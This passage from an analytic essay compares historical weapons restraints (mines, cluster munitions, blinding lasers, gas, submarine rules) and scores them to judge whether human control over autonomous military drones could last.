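The treaty's withdrawal clause probably affected the timing of withdrawals. A state must give six months' notice, and if it is at war when the notice runs out, it stays bound until the war ends. A government that fears invasion therefore has to leave while it is still at peace. Ukraine did not, and says it has "suspended" the treaty for the duration of the war. Global Rift reports that Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this. Mines and explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020.

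The stigma has weakened, but it hasn't disappeared. The five states gave notice and publicly explained their decisions to leave. Perttula reports in *Painostuskampanja yrittää estää Suomen ja Puolan miinahankinnat* (2026) that a campaign group wrote to the UN secretary-general, EU officials, the Red Cross and foreign ministers to stop the Finnish and Polish purchases. The letter shows that campaigners are still active, though not that either government is listening. FOI also expects the exits to create practical difficulties, particularly in joint operations between Finland and Sweden, which interprets the treaty strictly.

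According to the mine-clearance charity MAG, the mine treaty inspired the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. Cluster bombs scatter bomblets, some of which fail to explode and lie in fields for years. American and British aircraft reportedly dropped 380,000 bomblets in Kosovo. A failure rate of 5% would have left 19,000 on the ground. Scharre and Lamberth found no use by any member of the treaty up to 2022. But Russia, Ukraine and the United States are outside the treaty. Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions against each other, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first member to leave the treaty.

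One of the treaty's exemptions works against the human-control norm, because the drafters treated automatic target selection as a safety feature. A munition is exempt from the ban if it carries fewer than ten bomblets and each one is heavy, can disable itself and is "designed to detect and engage a single target object".

The ban on blinding lasers has the best record of compliance. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted it by consensus in 1995, before any army had widely fielded such a weapon. It covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently, so armies may still use lasers to dazzle an enemy briefly or to guide bombs. No army is known to have used a laser designed to blind. Armies gave up little by accepting the ban, so it is weak evidence about how they would treat a rule that made them lose battles.

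### Rival explanations of restraint

Political scientists disagree about why some of these limits held. Legro (1997), in *Which norms matter?*, compared submarine warfare, bombing and gas in the Second World War. He found that military culture, an armed service's settled view of how it ought to fight, was a better guide to which limits lasted than how specific, long established and widely accepted the rules were. The submarine rules were strong by those three measures but collapsed almost at once. The Royal Air Force had built itself around bombing the enemy's homeland, while the Luftwaffe had trained mainly to support the army. No major army regarded gas as a proper part of its way of fighting.

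On this account, an army's attitude to level 5 drones will depend on whether it sees drone warfare as a pilot's craft. Ukraine's drone forces are built around their pilots, so they have reason to keep pilots in charge. The planned American Autonomous Warfare Command might develop a different culture. The theory's weakness is that culture may reflect circumstances. For example, an island without a large army tends to invest in bombers, and a navy that can't win on the surface tends to invest in submarines.

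Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald argued in the 1990s that chemical and nuclear weapons became taboo. Many leaders, they argued, came to believe that a civilised state does not use them, and so stopped weighing the advantages case by case. Their best evidence comes from wars in which the enemy could not retaliate in kind. The United States did not use gas against Japanese troops dug into Pacific islands, or nuclear weapons in Korea or Vietnam. But American planners did consider gas for the invasion of Japan, and despite the taboo, Japan used gas against Chinese soldiers and the Syrian government used it against civilians.

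Fedorov's openness about the tests in Crimea suggests that no taboo yet protects human control. The taboo on gas took about a century of treaties to establish and drew on an older horror of poison, while "killer robots" have been a diplomatic issue for little more than a decade.

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, explain how a norm spreads. Campaigners persuade a few governments, others imitate them, and eventually people take the norm for granted. Imitation rarely becomes widespread before about a third of states have adopted the norm. In May 1997, the number of states supporting the land mine ban reached 60, about a third of the total, and the treaty followed within seven months.

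By that measure autonomous weapons may have passed the tipping point, since Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states as supporting binding rules or open to them, and a third of today's UN members is 65. But being open to a treaty is a much weaker commitment than adopting a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink also stress "critical states", those whose refusal would defeat the purpose of the norm. France and Britain, which both made land mines, backed the ban in 1997. For drones the critical states include Russia, Ukraine, the United States and China. The model also does little to explain reversals such as the five withdrawals.

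Scharre and Lamberth summarise six criteria from the legal scholar Sean Watts for how easily a weapon can be regulated. Weapons are harder to regulate if they are effective, if armies already use them widely and if military doctors can treat the wounds. Notoriety makes regulation easier, while novelty and the power to upset the existing order have mixed effects. The medical criterion makes autonomous drones harder to regulate, because shrapnel does the same damage whether a pilot or a program chose the target. Most of the older bans grew out of disgust at a particular kind of injury, and campaigners against autonomous drones can't appeal to that disgust.

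Scharre and Lamberth put more weight on whether states can keep a rule once they have agreed to it. They conclude that a simple, complete ban generally lasts better than a rule that allows a weapon in some circumstances but not others. They also conclude that a rule's legal status makes little difference, and that the fear of an enemy responding in kind matters more.

### Seven cases and six conditions

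The table scores each case on six conditions drawn from this work. A 2 means the condition favours restraint, a 1 means the evidence is mixed, and a 0 means the condition works against restraint. A weapon scores higher if it has little military value, if the limit is clear, if others can see violations, if victims can retaliate in kind, if armies have good substitutes and if few states or groups hold it. The drone rows cover only attacks on people and crewed vehicles.

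| Case | Value | Line | Visibility | Retaliation | Substitutes | Holders | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines against merchant ships | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | Failed |
| Bombing of cities, 1939–40 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 7 | Failed |
| Gas, Second World War | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 11 | Held between major powers |
| Naval mines under the 1907 rules | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Mostly failed |
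| Anti-personnel mines | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | Held for most members |
| Cluster munitions | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | Held for most members |
| Blinding lasers | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 | Held so far |
| Drones at level 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | In daily use |
| Drones at levels 4 and 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 | Rare so far |

Submarines score 0 for retaliation because the British blockade had driven most German merchant ships from the sea, leaving Britain few to sink in return. City bombing scores 0 for substitutes because Britain had hardly any other way to strike Germany after France fell. Lasers score only 1 for visibility because a doctor can see a burnt retina but can't tell what the laser's designers intended.

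The total scores are a poor guide to whether a limit held. City bombing has 7 points and its limit failed, while land mines have 5 and theirs mostly held. The columns for a clear line and for substitutes are much better guides. Every limit that failed scores 0 on both, and every limit that at least partly held scores 1 or 2. Scharre and Lamberth consider retaliation very important, but the limit on city bombing failed despite scoring 2 for it. Retaliation seems to work only when both sides can tell a deliberate breach from an accident.

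### How drones score

Level 2 scores 0 for military value because terminal guidance greatly raises the hit rate for the price of a small module. It also scores 0 for the line, because armies have fired homing missiles for decades and would find it hard to explain why a cheap drone may not home in on its target too. Visibility gets 1 because investigators can find a guidance module in a wreck, but a video doesn't show whether the pilot used it. Both armies in Ukraine already fly these drones, so neither can threaten to start. Fibre-optic cable is a partial substitute, and dozens of states and some armed groups could get the software. A limit with these scores would almost certainly have failed, and hardly anyone proposed one.

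Drones at levels 4 and 5 score 1 for value. They add little while pilots can still choose targets, but they could strike targets that no control link reaches. The line, "a person chooses every target", also scores 1. It is nearly as simple as "no gas", but a hurried operator at level 3 can approve everything the software proposes, and a tank can drive away after a commander has chosen it.

They score 0 for visibility because the same module can serve level 2 and level 5, and the difference may be a setting. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts AI with nuclear missiles, which inspectors could tell apart by measuring neutrons. No comparable measurement reveals how an AI system will behave. This is a serious handicap, but it doesn't rule out a limit that holds. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*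 (2023) finds that only two major non-nuclear agreements since 1945 have required verification, so most of the limits that held did not require it.

Retaliation gets 1. An enemy could answer with level 5 drones of its own, but it would first have to notice the attack, and its reply would add little to the harm piloted drones already do to soldiers. Substitutes get 2 because piloted drones, cables and terminal guidance cover most of the same tasks today. Holders get 0 because the software is easy to copy, though few armies have working versions. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that agreements are harder to maintain when many actors can get a technology and one defection tempts others.

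Two of these scores could fall quickly if jamming kept pilots from choosing targets and cables couldn't reach them. The score for value would drop from 1 to 0 and the score for substitutes from 2 to 0, making the total 2, the same as for naval mines.

### Mines also kill with nobody choosing the victim

The land mine is the oldest common weapon whose victims are not chosen by a person. A soldier decides where to bury it, and whoever steps on it sets it off. On the scale of delegation, it resembles a level 5 weapon with a very crude sensor. Armies used mines for decades without much worry about who made the final decision, so the norm of human control was never universal.

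Supporters of the 1997 Ottawa treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, were mainly concerned about farmers and children losing legs years after a war. The treaty permits anti-vehicle mines, which also explode without a person choosing the victim. A drone whose battery lasts half an hour doesn't cause the same long-term harm unless it fails to explode. The treaty is therefore weaker support for the human-control norm than it first appears.

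Mines and drones also endanger civilians in different ways. Mines stay in place, so an army can fence a minefield and civilians can learn to avoid it. Fences don't protect people from a drone that flies in search of them. But drones could be more selective than mines, because their software can in principle tell a tractor from a tank, while a child can set off a pressure plate meant for a soldier. Governments that accept anti-personnel mines will therefore find it awkward to argue that a more selective weapon is morally unacceptable. These include the five states that left the treaty, as well as Russia and the United States, which never joined.

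Mines are most useful as a precedent against the objection that autonomy can't be banned because it is a way of using a weapon. The treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as one designed to be exploded by a person's "presence, proximity or contact". A Claymore, a mine that sprays steel balls in one direction, can go off when someone touches a tripwire or when a soldier presses a trigger. Members may keep Claymores for use with the trigger but not with the tripwire, so whether the same mine is lawful depends on whether a person decides to fire it.

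The laser protocol bans a laser even if blinding is only one of its combat functions, so an army can't avoid the ban by adding a second function. A drone treaty could likewise ban any drone with a level 5 mode, even if it has other modes. Enforcement would be harder than with tripwires, which an inspector can see. Inspectors would have to search a drone's software for a hidden mode, and an army could install that mode later with an update.

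### The closest precedent

The closest precedent for a limit on autonomous drones is the rule that submarines had to surface before attacking merchant ships. The rule restricted how navies used submarines but didn't ban them, so the same submarine could obey it one day and break it the next. Obeying it also made the attacker vulnerable. Surfacing exposed a submarine to attack, and a drone with a person in charge usually needs a radio link that the enemy can jam. Britain made the rule harder to follow by arming its merchant ships, much as armies now add jammers to their lorries. If the comparison holds, human control will last until the enemy makes it too great a disadvantage, and then it could collapse within weeks.

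The comparison fails partly because drone crews have alternatives. A submarine captain who obeyed the rule had no other good way to stop a convoy, but a drone crew facing jamming can control the drone through a cable, lock on to the target from further away or send another drone. Armies have mostly responded to jamming in these ways so far. The submarine rule also protected merchant sailors, whom the law treated as civilians, while many drone targets are soldiers whom a pilot could lawfully kill.

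Outside pressure can also be harder to apply to autonomous drones than it was to submarines. Germany limited its submarine attacks in 1915 and 1916 mainly because it feared war with the United States, and it could not hide the sinking of a liner. Ukraine depends heavily on foreign support and might be just as open to pressure, but its partners can't object to autonomous strikes they never hear about. Records showing who or what chose each target would give those partners some of the leverage the United States had over Germany.

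### A handful of cases, scored with hindsight

Seven cases can't prove much, especially when the person scoring them knows how they ended. A column that divided the seven at random into groups of four and three would have a 1 in 35 chance of matching the results. With six such columns, the chance of at least one match is 1 − (34/35)⁶, or about 16%. Two columns match here, but they aren't independent, because armies find it easier to agree on a clear line when they have something else to use.

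The selection is also biased towards weapons that somebody tried to regulate. Most weapons are never regulated, so armies usually adopt whatever works. Even when states follow a rule, they may follow it only in wars with states they consider equals. According to Boyd and colleagues, many colonial powers argued that the 1899 ban on expanding bullets, which flatten in the body and cause larger wounds, applied only to wars between European nations.

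Two cases outside the table offer a limited check. The ban on expanding bullets mostly held in later wars. Its rule was clear, and armies could use ordinary bullets instead. The medieval Church's ban on crossbows was just as clear but failed completely, because few other weapons let a man with little training kill an armoured knight. So a clear rule was not enough, and bans have held more often when another weapon could do the same job. For drones, the alternative is human piloting, which depends on whether the link to the pilot keeps working.
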